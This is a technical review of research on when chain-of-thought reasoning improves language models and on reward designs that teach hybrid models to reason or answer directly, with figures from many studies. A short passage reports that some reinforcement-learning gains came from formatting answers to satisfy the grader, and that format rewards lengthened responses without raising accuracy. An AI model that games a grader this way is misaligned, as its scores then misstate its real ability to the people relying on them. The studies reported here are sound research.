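Reasoning can improve factual recall even when a question requires no chain of deductions. When Gekhman and colleagues turned on Gemini 2.5 Flash's full reasoning, it gained 7.3 points on the corrected SimpleQA subset and 11.2 on EntityQuestions, slightly more than it gained with filler alone. Most of these questions ask for a single fact and need no deduction. Some questions in the SimpleQA subset are labeled as needing reasoning or several steps. The team found no evidence that reasoning helped more on these, but there were too few of them to rule out a modest difference.

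Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that models trained to reason had not stored, compared with 40% to 65% of the stored facts that these models could not reliably recall directly. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for facts from popular ones.

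Reasoning therefore rarely makes up for knowledge that a model lacks, but the strongest models lack little. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in the test, yet failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. Reasoning can therefore help these models with factual questions more often than the early results suggested.

Reasoning can also introduce false information. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote while reasoning about SimpleQA questions. Its final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all those facts were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions could lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the team compared responses to the same question.

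Judgements about people's feelings and beliefs fit the account less well. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking modes on sentiment tasks. Thinking improved results in 12 of 14 comparisons on a dataset with many emotion labels, but had mixed effects on simpler tasks such as classifying product reviews. Choosing between similar emotions does not obviously involve calculation, and it does not require an obscure fact.

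*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what characters know or believe. Models answered different questions correctly with extensive reasoning than with none, and they did best with a moderate amount. This pattern can make the average gain from reasoning look small even when choosing the right amount for each question would help considerably.

Three conditions together would predict the gain from reasoning better than subject alone. The model must make errors when it answers directly, have access to the information needed to correct them, and be able to use that information in its reasoning. On some SyntaxBench tasks, models already score nearly perfectly when answering directly, so they have few errors to correct. On many ActiveVision questions, the model appears to lack access to the information it needs, and the weaker models in SciResearch-Eval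 may be unable to use the information they have. However, these conditions explain the results after the fact, and none of the studies described here used them to predict the gain on a new set of tasks.

### Limits of comparing the two modes

Measured gains from reasoning can partly reflect how a model was trained. If its training contained many more reasoned answers than direct ones, switching reasoning off may hurt its performance for reasons unrelated to the question. Gekhman and colleagues call this ON/OFF bias. Their filler experiment controlled for it by keeping Gemini in reasoning mode with both the short and the long filler. The long filler worked better, so at least part of the benefit came from the extra computation. Changing an effort setting cannot separate these effects, because it changes both the amount and the content of the reasoning.

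The opposite bias, understating the benefit of written reasoning, arises when direct answers still contain reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found such reasoning in Qwen3-8B's answers to maths and science questions with thinking turned off. Comparing these answers with those given with thinking turned on measures only how much a separate reasoning block helps beyond reasoning in the answer.

Whether a model chooses to reason depends on the probability that training has given the control token, so even an accurate measurement of the gain from reasoning does not show that it will. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt slightly improved four reasoning models on factual questions. GPT-OSS-20B gained 1.1 points on one dataset and 1.3 on another. The same instruction did not help on MATH, perhaps because reinforcement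 learning had already taught the models to reason well about maths. The models reasoned with or without the instruction, so the experiment tests how well they reasoned rather than whether they chose to, but it shows that they did not reason in the most helpful way by default.

To choose well, a model must also recognise in advance which questions need reasoning, and this may be hard for factual recall. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models needed reasoning to recall 10% to 20% of the facts.

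## Training that rewards only correct answers

The best-known experiment with outcome rewards is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained to predict text, and applied GRPO without first fine-tuning it on example responses. At each training step, the model answered each of 32 questions 16 times, and automatic checkers scored the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that over 10,400 steps the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its responses grew steadily longer. The model also went back over earlier steps more often, and the word "wait" became much more common in its reasoning.

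R1-Zero had little chance to learn when to skip reasoning. Its prompt instructed it to reason between think tags before answering, and a format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, rewarded it for using the tags. The experiment therefore shows how much a model reasons under this kind of training, but not how often it would choose to. Responses were also limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, when the developers doubled the limit and both response length and accuracy jumped.

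### How GRPO's arithmetic can lengthen answers

R1-Zero's reasoning may have grown longer during training partly because longer reasoning produced more correct answers and was reinforced, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that some of the growth may come from a flaw in GRPO. GRPO usually averages the training loss over the tokens of each answer, which amounts to dividing the answer's advantage by its length.

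Suppose a model gives two right answers to a question, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and two wrong answers of the same lengths. Half the answers are right, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. Dividing by length gives these weights:

| Answer | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.01 per token | +0.001 per token |
| Wrong | −0.01 per token | −0.001 per token |

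When training divides the update from each answer by the answer's length, it reinforces each token of a correct answer ten times as strongly as each token of a correct answer ten times as long. It discourages the tokens of wrong answers in the same proportion, so the model drifts towards shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. In a hybrid model, this division also weakens the update to a control token that starts a long answer. *Thinkless* corrects this imbalance.

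Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with an outcome reward. They compared standard GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Responses lengthened under both methods as the reward rose, but only under standard GRPO did they keep lengthening after progress on the reward had slowed. Wrong answers on test problems were also much shorter under Dr. GRPO. The flaw therefore seems to explain the later growth and the long wrong answers better than it explains the early growth. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

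Researchers disagree about how much the flaw matters. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that harder training questions produce more wrong answers, which should make outputs longer until the model can solve most of the questions. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is small in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance within each step, and larger in a related method, GSPO.

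The flaw may not have affected R1-Zero, since the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* shows no division by length. Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "aha" and rechecked its work on MATH questions before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did this more often, but the responses in which it did so were not necessarily more accurate.

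### Choosing among patterns a model already has

If the base model already rechecks its work, reinforcement learning may mostly change how often it does so. Chen, Li and Zou (2025) studied this in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, using number puzzles, long sums and problems adapted from MATH. They sorted responses by pattern, such as checking after every step or only at the end. To measure a pattern's success rate, they gave the model the beginning of a response that followed that pattern and let the model finish.

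After training with an outcome reward, the models used the more successful patterns more often, while each pattern's success rate sometimes hardly changed. Chen and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model, that this training converges on the pattern with the highest success rate. Convergence is fast if the model already reasons well and slow otherwise, though good supervised fine-tuning beforehand can speed up the slow case.

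Their model first picks a pattern and then produces an answer, just as a hybrid model picks a mode and then answers. If the only two patterns are reasoning and answering directly, the average reward follows the earlier formula without its price, d + p(r − d). Basic gradient training then changes the log-odds of reasoning, log(p / (1 − p)), at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)(r − d)

This is positive whenever reasoning improves accuracy. With no penalty for reasoning, training on either the easy or the medium-difficulty question in the earlier break-even example pushes the model towards reasoning. The push from the easy question is 45 times weaker, because reasoning improves accuracy by only 0.01 on that question, compared with 0.45 on the other. GRPO narrows this difference because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is small when nearly all answers are right.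 If the model reasons half the time and the groups are large, the push from the easy question is about 11 times weaker.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested whether a model can learn to use different strategies for different problems. Their problems used arithmetic modulo 11, with made-up symbols in place of numbers. Evaluation problems gave a starting value and a list of operations and asked for the result. Inversion problems instead gave the result and asked for the starting value.

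The team then fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions. One was trained only on forward solutions, which apply the operations in order, and another only on backward solutions, which undo them from the end. The third was trained on both, assigned to problems at random. Either strategy can solve either kind of problem, but the less natural one requires setting up and solving an equation. The team then trained all three versions on longer problems using GRPO with an outcome reward. The table shows accuracy on these longer problems before and after GRPO.

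| Strategies taught | Inversion problems | Evaluation problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 10.7% → 11.0% | 97.1% → 99.3% | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Backward only | 38.9% → 96.0% | 11.9% → 11.6% | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Both | 27.1% → 94.1% | 64.3% → 97.1% | 47.0% → 95.7% |

The model that could already use both strategies learned within about 40 training steps to work forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems. After that, it mainly got better at carrying out those strategies. The other two models never learned the strategy they had not seen.

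The researchers also varied the mix of problems in reinforcement learning. When evaluation problems made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the training set, the share of forward solutions was close to the same percentage, and accuracy was nearly perfect each time. How often a model uses a strategy can therefore follow the training mix even while the model picks a suitable strategy for each problem.

Rewarding only correct answers does not guarantee that a hybrid model will learn to match its mode to the question. In the arithmetic experiment, each strategy was clearly better on one kind of problem, so the reward favored keeping both. But a direct answer often takes less computation than a reasoned one and is seldom more accurate, so a reward for correctness alone seldom favors it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning settled on a single output format, which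 was not always the best one.

A model's internal activity also suggests that short training mostly changes how the model uses abilities it already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked interpretable features inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during GRPO. Training mainly strengthened features for formatting and layout, such as breaks between steps and the edges of mathematical expressions. Artificially strengthening those features in the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%.

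Some of the improvement therefore came from presenting answers in a form the grader accepted. Du and colleagues found 29 word problems that a related maths model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But much longer training did improve the mathematics, raising Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when the grader ignored formatting.

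### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also score higher by finishing more of its answers within the token limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) separates this effect from better reasoning in 20 released models. It compares each model with the one its training started from and divides the change in accuracy into finishing (answering before the limit), reliability (getting finished answers right) and reach (the gain from solving problems that the original model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the loss from the reverse).

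Accuracy is the share of answers a model finishes multiplied by the share of finished answers that are right. A model that finishes 60% of its answers and gets 80% of those right scores 48%. If training raises the share it finishes to 90% and it still gets 80% of those right, the score rises to 72%, entirely because the model finishes more answers.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score. On problems where reinforcement learning had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the original models scored 44% and the trained models 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the original models scored 80% on the same problems, so they could already solve many of them but had run out of tokens at the lower limit.

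Each model also had a limit during its own training. In 16 of the 20 cases, the original model already finished at least 93% of its answers to physics problems within that limit. In those cases, the average physics gain came almost entirely from reliability, which contributed 3.2 percentage points, while finishing contributed 0.2. In the other four cases, finishing contributed 7.8 points and reliability 0.2. Reach contributed at most 2.1 points on any of the four physics and maths test sets. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only five still counted as new solutions after further sampling or reading.

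The token limit also influenced whether reasoning became longer or shorter. An unfinished answer gets no reward, so a tight limit favours shorter answers. In Yang's own training run, with a limit of 12,000 tokens, words such as "wait" and "actually" became half as common, whereas in R1-Zero they became more common. Training with higher limits tended to lengthen answers. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B started from a model that finished 98% of its answers within 2,000 tokens, but after training it finished only 65% within that length.

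Under a token limit, a finished answer earns full credit whatever its length, so the limit does not penalize length in the sense of the break-even rule. It can still favor direct answers by lowering accuracy when the model reasons. The 20 models do not provide a test of this, because all of them started from models that already reasoned before answering.

### Where reasoning grew and where it shrank

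Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* that outcome rewards do not always lengthen reasoning, although R1-Zero's growth in response length had given that impression. They trained Qwen2.5 base models separately on six domains, with 3,000 questions in each. The prompt mentioned think tags, but the outcome reward ignored them.

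Responses became longer in maths and science, and shorter in code, logic and questions about tables. They hardly changed in simulation tasks, where the model had to work out a program's output or the input it had received. Accuracy could improve while responses shrank, so longer reasoning was not the only way to earn more reward.

The other domains in the training mix could also change how response length developed. When Cheng and colleagues trained one model on all six domains together, its logic responses first lengthened and then shortened, whereas those of a model trained on logic alone shortened throughout. Answers about tables stayed short under both mixed and single-domain training.

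The results for code differ between studies. *RL in the Wild* (2025) reports that responses lengthened during training on maths and programming, but shortened on tasks that required search tools. The paper attributes the shortening to the model needing less reasoning to finish a task as it gets better at using tools. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), DeepSeek researchers trained a model to judge other models' answers. Its judgements lengthened most on reasoning questions, barely changed on chat and became slightly shorter on safety questions, even though length was not part of the reward.

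The starting model and prompt also affect response length. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) used outcome rewards to train several models to predict the effects of transit incidents. With one prompt, most averaged fewer than 300 tokens after training, although a maths-trained Qwen model had started at about 720. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 600 to 900 tokens, perhaps because it had already learned to reason at length.

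Rewarding format can keep responses long without making them more accurate. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. When the reward depended only on the answer, responses quickly became short. Adding a format reward kept them near their original length, but accuracy ended up about the same. Nearly all the longer responses contained Python code, yet the model did not work through the code to get its answer.

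These studies show that outcome rewards can reduce the amount of reasoning, but none measured the reasoning rate, so they don't show that models learned to skip reasoning.

### How maths training removed the choice

Lou and colleagues measured how outcome-based training affected whether a model reasoned explicitly or answered directly. They first fine-tuned their *AdaCoT* model to do both, then trained it with reinforcement learning on difficult maths problems whose answers a program could check. A later, broader stage added penalties for reasoning too much or too little.

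After the maths stage, they tested the model on their 1,000 everyday prompts, about half of which were labelled as needing reasoning. Recall is the share of those labelled prompts on which the model reasoned. Precision is the share of its reasoned responses that were to those prompts, and accuracy is the share of all prompts on which its choice matched the label. The number of reasoned responses in the second column can be calculated from the other three figures.

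| Stage | Reasoned responses | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | about 321 | 0.616 | 0.959 | 0.795 |
| After maths training | about 994 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| After maths training with masking | about 357 | 0.670 | 0.938 | 0.813 |

The maths stage raised the reasoning rate on everyday prompts from about 32% to 99%. The model had almost entirely stopped choosing whether to reason, a failure known as collapse. Its recall was perfect only because it reasoned on nearly every prompt, and its accuracy was close to the 50% it would have got by always reasoning.

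This is to be expected when reasoning helps on nearly every training problem. When the model sampled both modes on a hard maths problem, the reasoned answers were usually more accurate, so the updates favoured the token that starts reasoning. The same parameters also determine whether the model reasons on everyday prompts. On a maths-only training set, a model that reasons on every prompt gets the same reward as one that reasons only on maths, so the reward does nothing to preserve the distinction between maths and other prompts.

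Collapse is also hard to reverse with the same training. As p approaches 1, the factor p(1 − p) in the earlier formula approaches zero. The model then produces hardly any direct answers for the training method to compare with reasoned ones.

Lou and colleagues prevented the collapse with selective loss masking, which left the control token out of the training loss during the maths stage. Rewards no longer acted directly on the choice of whether to reason, but training still improved the reasoning and the answers. The reasoning rate on everyday prompts rose slightly, to about 36%, and accuracy was a little higher than before the maths stage. These small changes are unsurprising, because updates from the other tokens still altered parameters that affect the choice.

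Masking preserves the habits a model learned earlier, including its mistakes. After the masked maths stage, the model still gave direct answers to about a third of the prompts labelled as needing reasoning. The labels are judgements made by an auxiliary model and checked by people, so these scores do not measure how often reasoning would have improved the answer.

Adding everyday prompts to the maths stage might not have prevented the collapse. If direct and reasoned answers to a simple request earn the same reward, these prompts do not counteract the push towards reasoning from the maths problems. An outcome reward favours a direct answer only where it is more likely to be right. To make a model prefer direct answers when they are just as good as reasoned ones, the reward must penalise reasoning.

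## Training that puts a price on reasoning

Some training rewards give a reasoned answer a lower score than an equally good direct one. Some developers reduce the reward for correct answers that follow reasoning, while others add a bonus for direct answers or favour reasoning only when its answers beat direct ones by a margin. Developers can also penalise reasoning on prompts that another model has labelled as not needing it. All of these methods push models towards direct answers on easy questions, but they differ in which harder questions justify reasoning.

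### Rewards for each combination of mode and result

Fang and colleagues trained *Thinkless* with three reward values. A right direct answer earns 1, a right reasoned answer earns 1 − γ, and a wrong answer of either kind earns −1, where γ is between 0 and 1. As before, let d be direct accuracy on a question and r accuracy with reasoning. The average rewards are then

direct: d − (1 − d) = 2d − 1

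reasoned: (1 − γ)r − (1 − r) = (2 − γ)r − 1

so reasoning pays when

(2 − γ) · r > 2d

With γ = 0.5, for example, r has to be more than a third higher than d in relative terms. If d is 0.75 or more, no value of r is high enough, so the model does best to answer directly. On very hard questions, a small absolute improvement is enough, such as from 3% to just over 4%, because the discount applies only to right answers and the model seldom gives one.

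AutoThink, the method that Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Think*, introduced, starts from four reward values. A right answer earns 2 if direct and 1 if reasoned, while a wrong answer earns −1 if direct and 0 if reasoned. A direct answer therefore earns 3d − 1 on average and a reasoned one earns r, so reasoning pays when

r > 3d − 1

If d is below one third, a direct answer has a negative average reward, and reasoning is the better choice even if it never leads to a right answer. A model that learned this rule perfectly would reason on every question it had no chance of answering correctly. The reward would make it reason more often on harder questions, whether or not reasoning helped.

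### Rewards that require a margin

*Hybrid group policy optimization* (HGPO), the training method in *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models*, compares the two modes directly. For each prompt, it samples equal numbers of reasoned and direct answers and averages the scores in each mode. Reasoning wins only if

average score with reasoning > average direct score + δ

with δ set to 0.2. Answers in the winning mode earn 1 and the others earn 0, and this reward affects only the token that selects the mode. A second reward goes to the best answer within each mode and trains the content of the answers.

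For maths questions scored 0 or 1, the rule amounts to r − d > 0.2. It is coarser in practice because training used only four answers per prompt, two in each mode. Each mode's average can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so any margin between 0 and 0.5 gives the same winner as 0.2. Reasoning therefore wins more than half of the comparisons only when its true advantage exceeds about 0.23 to 0.29, depending on the question.

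The developers trained 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models on 76,000 maths and general prompts. Average scores on nine maths, code and chat benchmarks rose from 42.5 to 45.3 for the smaller model and from 56.4 to 63.1 for the larger. They also measured how often each model chose the higher-scoring mode on MATH-500, counting the shorter mode as correct when scores were close. This share rose from 41% to 54% for the smaller model and from 34% to 72% for the larger.

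Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, began with a constraint: make direct answers as frequent as possible without letting accuracy fall below that of the original model. To train on this, they turned the constraint into a bonus δ for direct answers. The advantage of an answer is

A = R + δ · (1 if direct, 0 if reasoned) − R_ref

R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and R_ref is the original model's accuracy on the same question, estimated from 16 earlier samples. Training makes direct answers more probable only if d + δ exceeds both r and R_ref. The main experiments use δ = 0.05, which makes this condition close to the break-even rule with a penalty of 0.05 for reasoning.

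The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 maths problems. On GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 53% shorter on average and its accuracy rose by 2.4 points. For the larger model, the figures were 40% and 2.3 points. The team also tried other bonuses with the smaller model:

| δ | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in response length |
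|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 | −33% |
| 0.01 | +2.8 | −36% |
| 0.02 | +2.9 | −39% |
| 0.05 | +2.4 | −53% |
| 0.075 | +1.2 | −52% |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −65% |

All changes are relative to the original model. Compared with the same training without a bonus, δ = 0.05 cut length by a further 20% of the original but lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. At δ = 0.1, accuracy fell below the original model's, which the constraint was supposed to prevent. A fixed bonus sets how much accuracy the model should trade for a direct answer, but it cannot guarantee a minimum accuracy.

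Even without a bonus, the model answered at least half of the GSM8K and MATH-500 problems directly. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that direct answers have an inherent advantage on simple problems. The 16,000-token limit may also have contributed, because reasoning that exceeded it received no reward.

### Where the rules disagree

The table applies the four rules to five questions, assuming the model has learned each rule perfectly. For AdaptThink, it also assumes the original model was no more accurate than r.

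| d | r | *Thinkless*, γ = 0.5 | AutoThink, first reward | HGPO, δ = 0.2 | AdaptThink, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.99 | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| 0.76 | 0.98 | Direct | Direct | Reason | Reason |
| 0.40 | 0.85 | Reason | Reason | Reason | Reason |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | Reason | Reason | Direct | Reason |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | Reason | Reason | Direct | Direct |

On the question with d = 0.15 and r = 0.30, reasoning doubles the chance of a right answer. *Thinkless* favours reasoning because 1.5 × 0.30 = 0.45 exceeds 2 × 0.15 = 0.30. AdaptThink also favours it, because the gain of 0.15 exceeds its bonus of 0.05. HGPO favours a direct answer because r would have to exceed 0.35. When d = 0.76 and r = 0.98, reasoning would remove most of the errors. The two margin rules, AdaptThink and HGPO, favour reasoning here, but the first two rules favour a direct answer.

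Two equally able models could therefore have very different reasoning rates on the same hard problems just because their developers chose different reward formulas.

### Penalties based on labels

Lou and colleagues let the price depend on whether their auxiliary model had labelled the prompt as needing reasoning. In the final stage of *AdaCoT*'s training, the reward was

R = R_base − α₁ · (reasoning omitted) − α₂ · (reasoning in excess) − (format error)

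R_base measures the quality of the response, and each term in brackets is 1 or 0. Reasoning is "omitted" if the model answers directly when the label calls for reasoning, and "in excess" if it reasons when the label calls for a direct answer. Apart from its effect on R_base, reasoning therefore lowers the reward by α₂ on prompts labelled for direct answers and raises it by α₁ on prompts labelled for reasoning. On prompts labelled for reasoning, the model thus earns more reward by reasoning unless doing so lowers R_base by more than α₁.

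The team said it used labels because a response in one mode doesn't show how well the model would have done in the other, and because the quality lost without reasoning is hard to measure on subjective tasks. The drawback is that any assumptions about subject matter in the labels also enter the reward.

The base model was far larger than those in the previous experiments, with 150 billion parameters, and the training data covered maths, law, medicine, dialogue, creative writing and general knowledge. Lou and colleagues trained four versions with different penalties:

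| α₁ (omitted) | α₂ (excess) | Reasoning rate on 15 benchmarks | Average score | Score when told to always reason | Reasoning rate on everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 43.1% | 59.7 | 64.8 | about 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 53.3% | 62.8 | 65.3 | about 49% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 65.4% | 64.3 | 64.9 | about 41% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 67.7% | 64.4 | 65.7 | about 19% |

The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall on the team's 1,000 everyday prompts. For comparison, the team's always-reasoning model averaged 65.0 on the benchmarks and its never-reasoning model 47.7.

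Switching at random between those two models, with reasoning on 53.3% of questions, would score about 56.9. The second version scored 62.8 at the same rate. With a system prompt that required reasoning on every question, it scored only 65.3, so its reasoned answers were not much better than the always-reasoning model's. Most of its lead over random switching must therefore come from choosing which questions to reason about, better direct answers, or both.

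Changing the system prompt leaves the weights the same, so it can also be used to measure how much skipping reasoning lowered each version's score. The first version lost 5.1 points when it chose for itself whether to reason, and the third lost only 0.6.

As the penalties moved in favour of reasoning, the reasoning rate rose on the benchmarks but not on everyday prompts. The fourth version had the lowest penalty for excess reasoning and the joint highest for omitting it, yet it reasoned on only about 19% of everyday prompts and failed to reason on 63% of the ones labelled for reasoning. Each setting had only one training run, so this result could be due to chance. Even so, developers cannot assume that a penalty tuned on benchmarks will have the same effect on everyday prompts.

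### Why models collapse even with a price

An outcome reward on maths pushed *AdaCoT* towards always reasoning. With a price, a model can collapse in either direction.

One cause is the division by answer length in the version of GRPO that Fang and colleagues started from. With one control token and T further tokens, each token has a weight of 1/(T + 1). The control token's weight is therefore 1/501 in a direct answer of 500 tokens and 1/10,001, about twenty times smaller, in a reasoned answer of 10,000 tokens.

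This difference in weight matters most once one mode has become rare. A token that the model already picks almost every time cannot become much more probable, so the model learns about the choice mainly from the rarer mode. If it nearly always reasons, it learns mainly from occasional direct answers, whose control tokens have twenty times the weight of those in reasoned answers. Once it nearly always answers directly, it has to learn mainly from the lower-weighted tokens of occasional reasoned answers. For the same difference in reward, it therefore stops reasoning much faster than it can start again.

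In the *Thinkless* experiment, a model trained with plain GRPO almost stopped reasoning on both hard and easy problems. Within 120 updates, it reasoned in fewer than 10 of the 1,024 responses used for each update.

The team's repair was to weight the control token separately:

loss for one answer = α · (control-token loss) + (1/T) · (sum of the losses on the other tokens)

With α = 1/1,000, the control token has the same weight in every answer. That weight is ten times what plain GRPO gives the token in the 10,000-token answer and half what it gives in the 500-token one.

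With this change, the model reasoned more often at first because its reasoned answers were more accurate. As its direct answers improved, it answered directly more often. A much larger α of 0.5 made the choice settle sooner, but the team warns that this can assign a question to reasoning before training has had time to improve the direct answer.

The repaired method roughly halved response length on MATH-500, from 5,675 tokens to 2,555, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 81.8%. Much of that loss came before reinforcement learning. After being fine-tuned to use both modes, the model scored only about 83% even when forced to reason. On the easier GSM8K problems, response length fell to a third of the original and accuracy rose slightly, from 83.5% to 84.2%.

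A model can collapse into always reasoning or never reasoning even when the loss weights tokens equally. Tu and colleagues gave every token in a batch the same weight, however long its answer, but their four-value reward still drove the model to reason every time. When they added a small reward for brevity, the model stopped reasoning altogether.

The first collapse may have happened because reasoning had the higher average reward at the start. Across five maths tests, the starting model scored 48.6% with reasoning and 37.5% when forced to answer directly. At those accuracies, the average reward is 0.486 for a reasoned answer and 3 × 0.375 − 1 = 0.125 for a direct one. Reasoning more on every prompt therefore raises the reward immediately, whereas learning which prompts suit direct answers takes longer, and by then direct answers may be too rare to learn from.

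### Keeping both modes in the training samples

HGPO avoids this shortage by drawing half of its samples in each mode. AdaptThink does the same by fixing the first token. In half the samples, that token is the closing think tag, which leaves the thinking block empty, and in the other half it is a common opening word such as "Alright". The original models almost never left the block empty, so when Zhang and colleagues ran plain GRPO instead, the model had no direct answers to learn from and kept reasoning throughout.

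Tu and colleagues obtained both modes with a smaller intervention. They added an ellipsis after the opening think tag in the prompt, and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 then sometimes closed the thinking block immediately and sometimes reasoned at length. Before training, this choice had no clear relation to the problem's difficulty. The team then trained the models in three stages.

The first stage adjusts the four reward values according to the share of reasoned answers in the batch. If that share is z, the adjustment for reasoned answers is

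2 · (z − 0.5), limited to between 0 and 1

At z = 0.9, for example, the adjustment is 0.8. A correct answer with reasoning gets a reward of 0.2 instead of 1, and a wrong one gets −0.8 instead of 0. Direct answers keep their rewards of 2 if correct and −1 if wrong. If direct answers become too common, a matching adjustment lowers their rewards.

The second stage restores the original four values and allows longer responses. The third stage adds a small term for length. A right answer one standard deviation longer than the average right answer to that question loses about 0.05, and a wrong answer that is longer than average gains a little.

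The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averaged over the five maths tests.

| Stage | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, ordinary prompt | 48.6% | 10,633 |
| After stage 1 | 45.6% | 6,465 |
| After stage 2 | 51.4% | 7,295 |
| After stage 3 | 51.7% | 5,108 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came in the second stage, and skipping it left accuracy at 47.6%. The third stage then cut token use by 30% without lowering accuracy. The results were worse for DeepScaleR-Preview, a model of the same size that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 56.7% to 57.3% by the end of the second stage, then fell to 55.7% in the third.

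### A reward for the decision itself

KAT-V1, a 40-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, is trained to begin each response with a short written judgement of whether the query needs reasoning, followed by a token that turns reasoning on or off. In *KAT-V1*, Zhan, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave the model a separate reward for making this decision well. Lou and colleagues had dropped a similar written judgement because it used extra tokens.

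The model first learned this format from about 3.5 million examples, roughly two thirds of them with reasoning. For nearly all the queries, a majority vote among several model outputs had determined whether to include reasoning. Reinforcement learning then used a "judge reward", which depends on whether the model correctly chose whether to reason, and an "answer reward", which depends mainly on the quality of the answer but also on the judge reward. The report gives no formula for these rewards, so we cannot derive a break-even rule as we can for the other methods.

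The 45,000 training samples covered maths, code and general queries, with more hard samples than easy ones. Zhan and colleagues warn that training only on easy queries, or only on very hard ones, can make the model always use the same mode, while training only on moderately difficult ones can make its preference unstable. They also found that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems alone biased the model towards reasoning, as happened in *AdaCoT*'s maths stage.

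During training, the average reasoning rate on ten benchmarks fell from about 90% to 66%, and tokens per response fell 19%, from 9,887 to 8,037. Tokens fell less than the reasoning rate, as expected if the model mainly stopped reasoning on questions that had needed little of it. The report does not compare the two rewards with a simpler one, so it does not show how much the judge reward contributed.

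### Comparing strategies on the same model

Most of these teams tested their methods on different models, datasets and token limits, but *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same conditions to compare three strategies for switching modes. The first is a system prompt that tells the model to leave its reasoning block empty on simple problems and use it fully on complex ones. The second is a router that assesses the problem and then selects a mode. The third starts with a direct answer and switches to reasoning if the answer shows signs of uncertainty.

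They tested all three without training and after GRPO on maths problems. In the GRPO reward, a wrong answer earns nothing and a right answer of t tokens earns

1 + 0.5 · max(0, 1 − t / t_ref)

where t_ref is the number of tokens the model uses when it always reasons. If a direct answer takes a tenth of that number, it earns 1.45 when right, so full-length reasoning pays only if r > 1.45d. Like the *Thinkless* reward, this requires a relative improvement in accuracy, and it asks for very little on questions the model usually gets wrong.

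The table gives averages for Qwen3.5-9B on five benchmarks in maths, science and code.

| Strategy | Accuracy, untrained → trained | Tokens, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 40.9% | 16,400 |
| Never reason | 42.4% | 5,500 |
| Prompt | 47.6% → 47.9% | 12,400 → 8,500 |
| Router | 44.1% → 44.6% | 14,300 → 5,000 |
| Start directly, then reason if uncertain | 45.8% → 44.9% | 21,200 → 14,100 |
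| AdaptThink, rebuilt by the team | 45.0% (trained) | 12,900 (trained) |

On this model, GRPO changed average accuracy by less than one point in each case but cut tokens by 31% to 65%.

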